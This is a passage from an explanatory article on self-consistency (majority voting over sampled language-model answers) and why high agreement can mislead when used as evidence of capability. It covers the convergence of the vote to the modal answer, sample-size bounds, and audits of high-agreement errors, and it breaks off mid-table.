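# Self-consistency as a measure of AI capability, and how it fails under paraphrase and domain shift

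## Sampling, majority voting and the argument from agreement to capability

Self-consistency is a method of getting an answer from a large language model by asking it the same question many times and keeping the most common final answer. The share of runs that gave that answer is the model's agreement with itself on the question. Researchers introduced the method in 2022 to raise scores on reasoning problems, and others soon began to use the agreement figure to judge how far to trust the answer. It is then easy to treat high agreement as a sign that the model has the skill the question requires. This inference is attractive because measuring agreement takes only computing time and doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but it rests on assumptions that repeating the same question cannot test.

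### Why one prompt gives many answers

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then either picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling.

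A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score z by T before applying the softmax, so that token i has probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy case in which a customer-service system has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Next token | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
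|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every column. At a temperature of 0.5, the top token is drawn about 87 times in 100, and at 2.0 it is drawn less than half the time.

Each sampled token can affect the ones after it, because the model uses the text so far to compute its next set of scores. One different word early in a solution can lead to a different method and a different result. Hydari and Iqbal list other sources of variation, including the mix of requests that a server processes together, small numerical differences and changes of model version, so even greedy decoding on a commercial service may not produce the same output each time.

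For a question with a definite answer, the wording of the solution hardly matters, so we can add up the probabilities of all the texts that end in the same answer. The total probability of a final answer a is P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r, a | x), where x is the prompt and r is a piece of written reasoning. For one prompt at fixed sampling settings, these totals make up the answer distribution, and the answer with the largest total is the modal answer. There are far too many possible texts to compute the sum directly, but we can estimate it by sampling. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) treats agreement as an estimate from samples of the probability of the model's most likely answer.

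### Ten answers to one question

In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic questions, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip with two stops, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance he rode between the stops, which is 25 miles.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 25, and ten samples from a model give 25, 25, 40, 25, 25, 45, 40, 25, 40 and 25. The most common answer is 25, which appears six times, so agreement is 0.6 and the majority vote returns 25. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) distinguishes two measures of accuracy. Sample accuracy is the share of samples that are right, which here is also 0.6. Majority-correctness is 1 if the vote is right and 0 if it is wrong, so here it is 1.

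If the same model had instead output 40 six times, 25 three times and 45 once, agreement would still be 0.6, because its formula doesn't use the correct answer. Sample accuracy would fall to 0.3 and majority-correctness to 0.

An answer can win a "majority" vote with four votes in ten if no other answer has more. The number of possible answers also affects how impressive a given level of agreement is. Ding points out that with four options, the winner always has at least a quarter of the votes, even if the model picks at random. On competition problems whose answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, random picks would almost never match.

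### Where the method came from

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which self-consistency builds on. The prompt contains a few worked examples that show the intermediate steps, and the model then writes out its own steps before answering, which makes it much better at complex reasoning. At first researchers combined this with greedy decoding, so each question got one solution.

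In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (March 2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues replaced the single greedy solution with a majority vote over several sampled solutions. They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several valid routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes can vary widely and so are less likely to produce the same number. In one of their examples, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding on PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, ignored the second stop and gave 40 miles. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

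The main experiment used PaLM-540B with eight handwritten worked examples and took 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7, with each token drawn from the 40 most probable. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with the vote. This required no further training, second model or extra human labels. The gain varied by model. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%, while a version of GPT-3 rose from 60.1% to 78.0%.

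Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that PaLM-540B assigned to the solution. This gave 74.1% accuracy, no better than an unweighted vote, because the model assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect solutions. Any useful information in the samples therefore came from how often each answer recurred.

They compare the method to the human experience of trusting a result more when different ways of thinking lead to it, which treats the samples somewhat like separate witnesses. The comparison is only partly right, because forty solutions from one model are drawn from the same answer distribution and reflect the same training. Ding lists things that could make every sample agree without making any of them right: a memorized shortcut, a shared misconception, or a preference for a certain position among the options. Such errors aren't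 spread across different answers, and taking more samples only brings the vote closer to the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

### Three uses of the same number

Agreement was originally used to choose an answer. For that purpose, the modal answer only has to be right more often than the greedy one, and the GSM8K result establishes that it is for those models on those problems. Voting can be worthwhile even when a quarter of the voted answers are wrong, as they were for PaLM-540B.

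Agreement can also serve as a score for confidence in the chosen answer. Wang and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and they suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. This is more cautious than treating high agreement as a sign that the model is right. According to Ding, systems now use agreement to decide whether to pass a question to a more expensive model, how many samples to draw, and when to decline to answer. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, define the underlying quantity as the probability that a new, independent response matches the answer being scored. They say it is "not a correctness probability", though they find that it tracks correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset. Agreement may not be the best score available.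 In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), it improved with more samples but consistently lagged behind the confidence that the models stated in words.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that is 80% confident on each of 100 questions should get about 80 of them right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average mismatch. To compute it, the evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If half the answers have a confidence of 0.9 but only 70% of them are right, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% are right, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

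AUROC measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the right answers score 1.0 and 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.8 and 0.4, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged but could ruin the calibration.

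The third use of agreement, and the main subject from here on, is to judge a model's skill rather than a single answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes agreement among its baseline methods for predicting whether a model can solve a question itself or should delegate it. Even there, agreement is not used alone, because the cut-off between "can" and "cannot" comes from 500 questions for which the experimenters already knew whether the model succeeded.

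Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, go further and rate whole models by consistency. They had 24 models judge which of two answers from other models was better, and measured how regularly each judge preferred the same model in a pair across many questions. This consistency had a 0.91 correlation with the judge's own Elo score, a rating based on human votes in head-to-head comparisons. Among the strongest models, the correlation was only 0.12. This measure also differs from agreement on a repeated prompt, because the questions changed from contest to contest. Most of the signal came from pairs of models far apart in ability, where one usually did give the better answer, so a judge that consistently picked the same model was probably usually right.

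Consistency and correctness are not linked by definition. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow from safety engineering and treat consistency as independent of raw capability. Their measure of outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 whether a system succeeds every time or fails every time.

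Evaluators use agreement to judge ability mostly because answer keys are expensive or missing. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), which tests AI models on eye charts, describes a consistency check as "a natural first screen when ground truth is scarce", though one model in the test was 96% consistent and 43% accurate. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, observe that evaluation without labels generally relies on an unstated assumption that consistency can stand in for correctness. Every method of estimating a model's performance from unlabelled data alone has to make some assumption, as *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) notes, and it is better to state that assumption explicitly.

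### The argument in four premises

In short, the argument is that the model gives the same answer nearly every time, so it can do this kind of task. That conclusion requires all of the following.

1. The agreed answer is right on this prompt.
2. It stays right when the prompt is reworded.
3. The skill carries over to variants of the task and to new domains.
4. The tested inputs include those where failure occurs.

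Zhang and colleagues divide results into four groups by whether the model is consistent and whether it is correct. Without an answer key, an evaluator can identify the consistent results but cannot tell which of them are correct.

The second premise concerns paraphrases, which ask for the same information in different words and have the same correct answer. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Agreement across paraphrases is a separate measurement from agreement across repeats. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both for one spatial task, on which GPT-5 matched its own answer 93.7% of the time when the prompt was identical and 85.7% of the time when it was only equivalent.

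The third premise covers larger changes. A variant changes the numbers, objects or layout of a task but requires the same skill, and its answer may differ. If Henry's trip is 80 miles long, the answer becomes 45. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, build their test from families of such variants because a good result on a single phrasing may reflect "lucky surface wording" rather than competence. Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it meets later. Wang and colleagues tested a small case of it with the task of joining the last letters of a list of words, so that "Elon Musk" gives "nk". The prompt showed examples with two words, while the test used four. PaLM-540B could achieve perfect accuracy on two words, but it reached 70.8% on four, even with voting.

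The fourth premise is more about the test than the model. A low-density input is a type of question that is rare in the training data or the test set, such as Henry's problem with the distances in furlongs. A test set of several hundred ordinary arithmetic questions may contain nothing like it, so a model could get a perfect score with perfect agreement and still fail every question of that type.

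One premise can hold while another fails, and each supports a wider conclusion than the one before. Checking the first is enough to say that the model answers this prompt reliably, which is often all that a particular application needs. Checking the second as well extends that conclusion to the same question in any wording. A claim about a capability also requires the third and fourth. Repeated sampling estimates P(a | x) for a single x, and all the premises after the first concern other values of x, so a thousand more runs on Henry's 60-mile trip would provide no evidence for them. The following sections examine what the vote converges to, then test the four premises in turn.

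## Why more samples favour the most common answer, right or wrong

As the number of samples grows, a majority vote becomes almost certain to pick the model's most likely answer. Accuracy on the question therefore approaches 100% if that answer is right and zero if it is wrong, even if the model often gives the right answer too.

### The vote converges to the modal answer

For a fixed prompt and sampling settings, let p(a) be the probability that one sample ends in answer a. Let a* be the most likely answer, and suppose its probability exceeds that of the second most likely answer by Δ > 0. The proof has three steps.

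1. By the law of large numbers, the share of samples that give each answer approaches that answer's probability as the number of samples n grows.
2. With enough samples, every share is therefore less than Δ/2 away from its probability. The modal answer's share is then above p(a*) − Δ/2. Every other answer has a probability of at most p(a*) − Δ, so its share is below p(a*) − Δ/2.
3. The modal answer now has the most votes, and the chance of this tends to 1 as n grows.

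The proof makes no reference to the correct answer. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the same result in *When More Sampling Hurts* and conclude that, as the number of samples grows, voting accuracy on a single question tends to 1 if the most common answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong, unless there is an exact tie for first place.

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.40 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.45, while the remaining 0.15 is spread over answers that rarely repeat. The table gives the chance that the vote is right, both in this case and with the two leading probabilities swapped. The first two rows are exact, with ties broken at random, and the last two use the normal approximation.

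| Samples | Vote is right (right 0.40, wrong 0.45) | Vote is right (right 0.45, wrong 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 5 | 45% | 54% |
| 101 | 29% | 71% |
| 1,001 | 4% | 96% |

The calculation for the larger samples uses the right answer's lead over the wrong one. Each sample changes the lead by +1, −1 or 0, with a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.92. After 101 samples, the expected lead is about −5 with a standard deviation of 9.3, so the right answer is ahead 29% of the time. After 1,001 samples, the expected lead is −50 with a standard deviation of only 29, so the right answer is ahead about 4% of the time.

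Five samples do slightly better than one even when the most common answer is wrong, because a small vote discards the scattered answers but is too small to reliably show which of the top two answers is more common. Accuracy can therefore rise at first and then fall as samples are added.

As the number of samples grows, the model's agreement in the first case settles at 0.45, while the vote becomes almost certain to return the wrong answer. A vote can therefore return the same answer every time even when agreement is quite low.

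### How many samples it takes

The gap between the two most likely answers determines how quickly the vote settles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, show that if the right answer leads by Δ, the vote returns it with probability at least 1 − δ once

n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ².

When there is only one rival, the formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent, bounded quantities falls far from its mean. Each sample changes the lead by at most 1 in either direction, and the expected lead after n samples is nΔ. The chance of a lead of zero or less is therefore at most exp(−nΔ²/2), and setting this bound equal to δ gives the formula.

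For 95% reliability, 24 samples are enough when the lead is 50 percentage points, about 600 when it is 10 points, and about 2,400 when it is 5 points. Sometimes fewer will do. In the example above, with a lead of 5 points, 1,001 samples were enough for 96%. But the dependence on 1/Δ² cannot be avoided in general, because Huang and colleagues construct cases in which a vote with 1/Δ² samples or fewer has a substantial chance of failing.

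They compare this with best-of-n, which draws n answers and returns the one that a separate scoring system rates highest. If the scorer always rates the correct answer highest, that answer only has to appear once, and 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ samples are enough. With a lead of 10 points, that is about 60 samples instead of 600. The saving comes entirely from the scorer, which provides information about correctness that a vote doesn't.

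Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a rate that covers right and wrong leaders alike. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the leader and the runner-up, and define

s = −ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²).

If the right answer is the most likely of m possible answers, the chance that the vote is wrong is at most (m − 1)e^(−ns). If a wrong answer is the most likely, the chance that the vote is right is at most e^(−ns), where p₂ now stands for the probability of the right answer. Both bounds shrink exponentially as n grows, so the vote settles quickly on the most likely answer, whether it is right or wrong.

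If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.90 and the right one with probability 0.10, (√0.90 − √0.10)² is 0.4, so each extra sample multiplies the limit by 0.6. If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.40, each extra sample multiplies the limit by 0.9985, so it barely falls. Voting therefore takes fewer samples to settle on a wrong answer when the model gives that answer more consistently.

Over a whole dataset, the improvement is slower than exponential. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* derives power-law patterns for how voting error changes with the number of samples. The gap between the two most common answers is wide for some questions and narrow for others, and the narrow ones can take many more samples to settle.

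### Coverage rises while the vote stalls

Bay and Yearick distinguish coverage from selection, both of which an evaluator can measure from the same samples. Coverage is the share of problems on which at least one sample is right. Selection means choosing one answer without knowing which samples are right, for example by majority vote.

If the right answer has probability p on a question, the chance that at least one of n samples is right, called coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the question where a wrong answer has probability 0.90 and the right one 0.10, coverage with fifteen samples is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. But the right answer wins the vote only if it appears at least eight times, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. As the number of samples grows, coverage approaches 100% while voting accuracy approaches zero.

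With more samples, voting accuracy on a benchmark converges to the share of problems where the answer the model gives most often is right. Bay and Yearick call this share the modal ceiling. It depends on the model, the prompts and the sampling settings, but not on the number of samples.

They measured the difference in sampling logs released by other researchers. One log held 256 solutions from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Coverage rose to 88%, while the vote levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples. Another log held 10,000 solutions from the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each GSM8K arithmetic question. Coverage there reached 100%, and the vote reached 87%.

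The gap appears with small samples too. Li and Long took nine samples per MATH-500 problem from GPT-4.1 mini and from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once on 6.6% of problems but a wrong answer appeared more often.

Coverage is useful when something, such as a proof checker or a good set of software tests, can recognise a right answer. But it tends to overstate ability, since a model that guesses at random among four options will almost certainly hit the right one within 20 attempts.

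### What repeated samples add to a benchmark score

A large number of samples can also make a benchmark score look more precise than it is. Suppose an evaluator draws n solutions to each problem and uses the share of correct solutions to estimate how well the model does on problems of that kind. Two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, because some problems are easy for the model and others are hard. A survey has the same difficulty when it interviews several people from one household, and Bay and Yearick borrow the statisticians' correction for it:

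n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here n_eff is the effective number of samples per problem, and ρ (rho) is the correlation in correctness between two attempts at the same problem. ρ equals the variance of the model's success rate across problems divided by s(1 − s), where s is the average success rate. If the model succeeds 66% of the time on half the problems and 34% on the other half, ρ is about 0.1.

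| Samples per problem | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 |

The effective number of independent samples never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 10 when ρ = 0.1. At that value, the tenth sample adds about a quarter of an independent sample, and the hundredth adds less than a hundredth of one.

Real correlations can be much higher. Bay and Yearick estimated values between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama 3 models on GSM8K and MATH, the collection MATH-500 is drawn from. At those values, 10,000 attempts at one problem tell an evaluator about as much about the benchmark average as two independent observations. An evaluator who wants to know how good a model is at a kind of problem should therefore use the budget to test more problems rather than repeat the same ones.

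Repeated samples on one prompt are close to independent draws, so the same formula does not apply to the vote, and a thousand votes on one question do not count as only ten. The correlation in the formula comes from differences between problems, which disappear when the problem is fixed. Bay and Yearick checked this with five separate sessions of the small Llama model and found that the correlation remaining within a problem was about 0.0007. The vote stalls because of the distribution the samples come from.

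### Sampling noise and systematic error

A wrong vote can have two causes. One is sampling noise, where the modal answer is right but the samples drawn happened to favour another. The convergence proof guarantees that more samples will remove this error. The other is systematic error, where the modal answer itself is wrong. More samples can't remove this error, because they all come from the same skewed distribution. Similarly, averaging more readings from a thermometer that runs two degrees high gives a steadier average that is still two degrees too high.

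In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with up to 30 samples per vote. Accuracy on problems 1 and 5 rose and then levelled off. On problem 3, the correct answer is 4, but the model answered 2 more often, and accuracy fell steadily as the votes got larger. This lowered the average accuracy over the three problems once votes exceeded 15 samples. With only three problems and five trials of each, the experiment can't show how common this is, but the decline on problem 3 is what the convergence proof predicts.

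Statistical guarantees for voting have the same limit. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, derive bounds on the chance that the vote has found the model's modal answer, some of which remain valid if the user checks the results along the way and stops early. *CITE* gives another procedure for certifying a chosen answer as the mode, and describes this as "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness". Such a certificate can justify ending the sampling, because more samples would probably not change the result. An evaluator still needs questions with known answers to learn how often the result is wrong. Li and Long checked against an answer key and found that a wrong answer had outvoted the right one on more than a quarter of MATH-500 problems for each of their two models.

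### Smaller gains on stronger models

When Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022, it added almost 18 percentage points to PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K. By late 2025, the gains on comparable tests were much smaller. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 250 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. Using 20 samples instead of one raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or one more correct answer, at about 20 times the cost. On MATH-500, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen.

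Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at around 10 samples and dipped slightly after 15. Loo attributes the dip to occasional wrong solutions among the samples. But when the most common answer is chosen by counting, occasional errors matter less as samples are added, so a real decline would have to come from questions where a wrong answer is the most common. In this experiment, though, a second model read the solutions and picked the most consistent answer instead of counting answers. The dip may be due to that model, or to chance.

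*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports similar figures for votes of five samples on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Six leading models gained between 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points, while two small ones, which started at 59% and 64%, gained 3.9 and 4.9. The study attributes the small gains to errors that leading models repeat in all five samples. This describes the remaining errors well but understates how many errors voting corrected. GPT-5's first sample was wrong on about 28 questions, and voting corrected 18 of them without making any right answers wrong.

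A small gain in points can thus be a large share of the available improvement. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with eight open-weight models and votes of eight samples. On MATH-500, the four models that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering gained 1.1 points on average, and the other four gained 3.5. The reasoning models had started much closer to 100%, so as a share of the errors available to fix, the gains were nearly identical, at 25.0% and 24.9%.

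Voting now improves scores less in absolute terms, mainly because the tests have become easy for the models, and a harder test could leave more room for improvement. Fifteen samples still take about fifteen times as much computing as one. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't seem to help. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of model, dataset and confidence-based voting method, and none beat a plain count by a statistically significant margin.

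### When voting helps

Voting improves accuracy on a question when the right answer is more likely than any other answer. *Slim-SC* (2025) points out that the right answer's probability can be below one half. Suppose it is 0.30, and seven wrong answers have a probability of 0.10 each. One sample is right 30% of the time, but by Li and Long's bound a vote of 101 samples is right at least 97% of the time. If there were instead only one wrong answer, with a probability of 0.70, a vote of 101 samples would almost never be right.

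This matters for weak models. In the log from the small Llama model, only 20% of the problems had a success rate above one half, yet the vote was right on 45%. More than half of its correct votes therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but with varying wrong answers. Wang and colleagues relied on this pattern when they argued that wrong solutions are less likely than correct ones to agree.

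The pattern is weaker in models that reason at length. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Turning reasoning on made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match in all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and both model sizes. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, cutting the average share of problems on which most samples were wrong from 37% to 14% across the ten comparisons.

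Since the benefit depends on the gap, it makes sense to draw more samples for some problems than for others. Li and Long calculate that extra samples help most where the right answer has a narrow lead, and don't help where a wrong answer leads. They tested an approximate version of this allocation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 659 GSM8K problems, using a few initial samples to decide how many more to draw. It made 42 errors with an average of 8.2 samples per problem, compared with 44 errors when every problem got nine samples. The initial samples can show that a lead is narrow, but not whether the leading answer is right.

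## Wrong answers that win with high agreement

Using self-consistency to measure capability assumes that the answers a model gives consistently are correct. Researchers tested this in 2026 by sampling the same prompt many times and checking the high-agreement answers against an answer key, mostly on questions that were hard for the models. Agreement gave some indication of whether an answer was correct, but a large share of the high-agreement answers were wrong.

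### An audit of 265,000 samples

For Ding's audit, 53 members of a graduate computer science course put questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They drew 50 samples each time at a temperature of 1, or 265,000 in total. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The rest came from AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number below 1,000.

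Ding computed the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct. A value of 0 would mean that questions with higher agreement were no more likely to have a correct majority answer. Across twelve combinations of model, prompting style and benchmark, the correlation was weaker on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38) than on AIME (0.31 to 0.59). One likely reason is that GPQA questions have only three wrong options, so mistakes match more easily.

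| Model on GPQA Diamond | Mean agreement | Correct votes | Agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong votes among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% of cases | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% of cases | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain-of-thought | 0.79 | 58% | 59% of cases | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% of cases | 48% |

The full-size model had the highest self-agreement, yet its votes were right slightly less often than mini's. On GPQA, 52% of its votes were wrong, and keeping only those with agreement of at least 0.8 lowered the error rate only to 48%. For mini with chain-of-thought, the same filter cut the error rate from 42% to 28%.

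More samples would not have removed most of these errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions it was given, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every course member who tried the question. Confidently wrong means that agreement was at least 0.8 and no more than 30% of the samples were right. On a few questions, every sample gave the same wrong option. A detector that relies on disagreement between samples cannot catch these self-consistent errors.

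The way the course gathered its data makes the exact figures less reliable. Course members wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the date of a run or the exact version of the model. Some GPQA questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key. To check the main result, Ding ran GPT-4.1 and mini again on 48 questions, with one prompt and fixed versions from April 2025. Mean agreement was again 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for mini, and each got 48% of its votes right. The larger model therefore does seem to agree with itself more without being more accurate, though this second run was too small to confirm that its calibration was worse.

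Ding also tried three newer models from Anthropic on the same 48 questions, with ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, had a mean agreement of 0.94 and got 58% of its votes right, while the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 63% right. When agreement was at least 0.8, 36% of Opus's answers and 20% of Sonnet's were wrong. With 48 questions, the accuracy gap between the two models is only two or three questions, and Ding could not control the temperature. The results are good evidence that newer models also make high-agreement errors, but they only weakly support the claim that the largest model in a family is generally the worst. For Sonnet, the rank correlation was 0.74, higher than for any GPT-4.1 model, so agreement can be fairly informative on hard questions.

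### How voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 samples on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each question, the study compared the chance that one sample is right with the chance that a 64-sample vote is right. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

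Voting can raise overall accuracy while lowering it on most questions, because the total gains can be larger than the total losses. Suppose a test has ten questions. On six of them, the right answer has a probability of 0.25 and one wrong answer has a probability of 0.60. On the other four, the right answer has a probability of 0.45 and no wrong answer exceeds 0.30. A single sample per question gets 33% right on average. Voting over many samples gets the six questions wrong and the four right, for a score of 40%. It lowers accuracy by 25 points on each of the six questions and raises it by 55 points on each of the other four.

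This lopsidedness has a general reason. If a wrong answer leads, the right answer has a probability below one half, so a vote can lower accuracy by at most 50 percentage points. If the right answer leads on a four-option question, its probability can be just over a quarter, so a vote can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. The measured extremes fit these limits. The largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

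The headline percentages can sound more alarming than they are, because a fall from 2% to zero counts the same as a fall of 47 points. Someone who had to answer all 198 questions with either model would still do better by voting. The percentages do show how often a wrong answer leads, which on this benchmark was more than half the time.

This is not very surprising for Llama, because its single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. If a model had no relevant knowledge but slightly favored one option on each question, that option would be wrong, and voting would hurt, on about 75% of questions. Qwen's result is better evidence because its accuracy was clearly above chance. To avoid reading a pattern into the data afterwards, Bahuguna used 47 questions to form the prediction that voting would hurt on at least a third of questions, then tested it on the other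 151. Voting hurt on 60.3% of those for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so these rates shouldn't be assumed to hold for stronger models.

### Why agreement failed as a rule for when to vote

If a system could predict which questions voting would hurt, it could take one sample on those and vote on the rest. Bahuguna used the answer key to pick the best number of samples for each question, and estimates that perfect choices would realistically add 10 to 12 points to Qwen's single-sample accuracy and 11 to 14 to Llama's.

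Bahuguna then tried to get some of this gain without the answer key. The method was to draw eight samples and return the most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise to take a full vote of 64. This scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, compared with 36.9% and 31.3% for taking the full vote on every question, but it used 37% and 29% fewer samples. Bahuguna tried 22 combinations of initial sample size and agreement threshold, and none beat ordinary voting by a meaningful margin.

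The relationship between agreement and correctness was too weak for the rule to exploit:

| Share of samples giving the leading answer | Leading answer right, Qwen2.5-7B | Leading answer right, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 52.5% | 28.6% |

For Qwen, only the top band stands out, and almost half of the answers in that band were wrong. Llama shows no visible trend. Its top band is the least accurate of the three, but that band contains just 35 questions, so this may be due to chance.

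Bahuguna leaves the failure of agreement as an open problem. I think part of the explanation is in the rule's design, however.

The rule returns the leading answer early when agreement is high and takes a vote when agreement is low. The vote also returns the leading answer, so the result can hardly ever differ from that of an ordinary vote. To do better, the rule would have to avoid the leading answer when it is wrong, but agreement doesn't identify those cases.

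The model's own token probabilities did not help either. Bahuguna measured how strongly Qwen favoured the option letter it wrote over the next most likely letter. In samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the typical odds were still at least 780 million to one. The preceding reasoning has apparently settled the letter by the time the model writes it. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) found that whole responses with higher probability were usually more often correct across the questions in a dataset, but they found no consistent relationship among responses to the same question. Probability can help identify questions that are easy for a model, but it does not reliably show which of two competing answers is correct.

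### Reasoning makes wrong answers match more often

Models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer are now common, but Bahuguna could not test any. Of the three Bahuguna tried, one was unavailable and the others needed more output than the study's budget allowed. Althoubi partly fills this gap by comparing Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning made matching errors more common all ten times.

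The study measures how concentrated a model's mistakes are with a collision index, which is the chance that two wrong samples on the same question give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The right answer to the problem about Henry's bike trip is 25. Suppose eight samples give 25 twice, 40 four times and 45 twice. Six samples are wrong, so C, the share of pairs of wrong samples that agree, is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 14/30, or about 0.47. If the six wrong samples had given six different numbers, C would be 0. Sample accuracy is 25% in both cases, but the vote returns 40 in the first and the correct 25 in the second.

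The five benchmarks were MATH-500, AIME, GPQA, AMC (another mathematics competition) and MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions from many subjects). The table gives the collision index and the share of questions at risk, meaning those on which fewer than half the samples were right. In each cell, the first figure is with reasoning off and the second with it on.

| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Questions at risk, 8B | Questions at risk, 32B |
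|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
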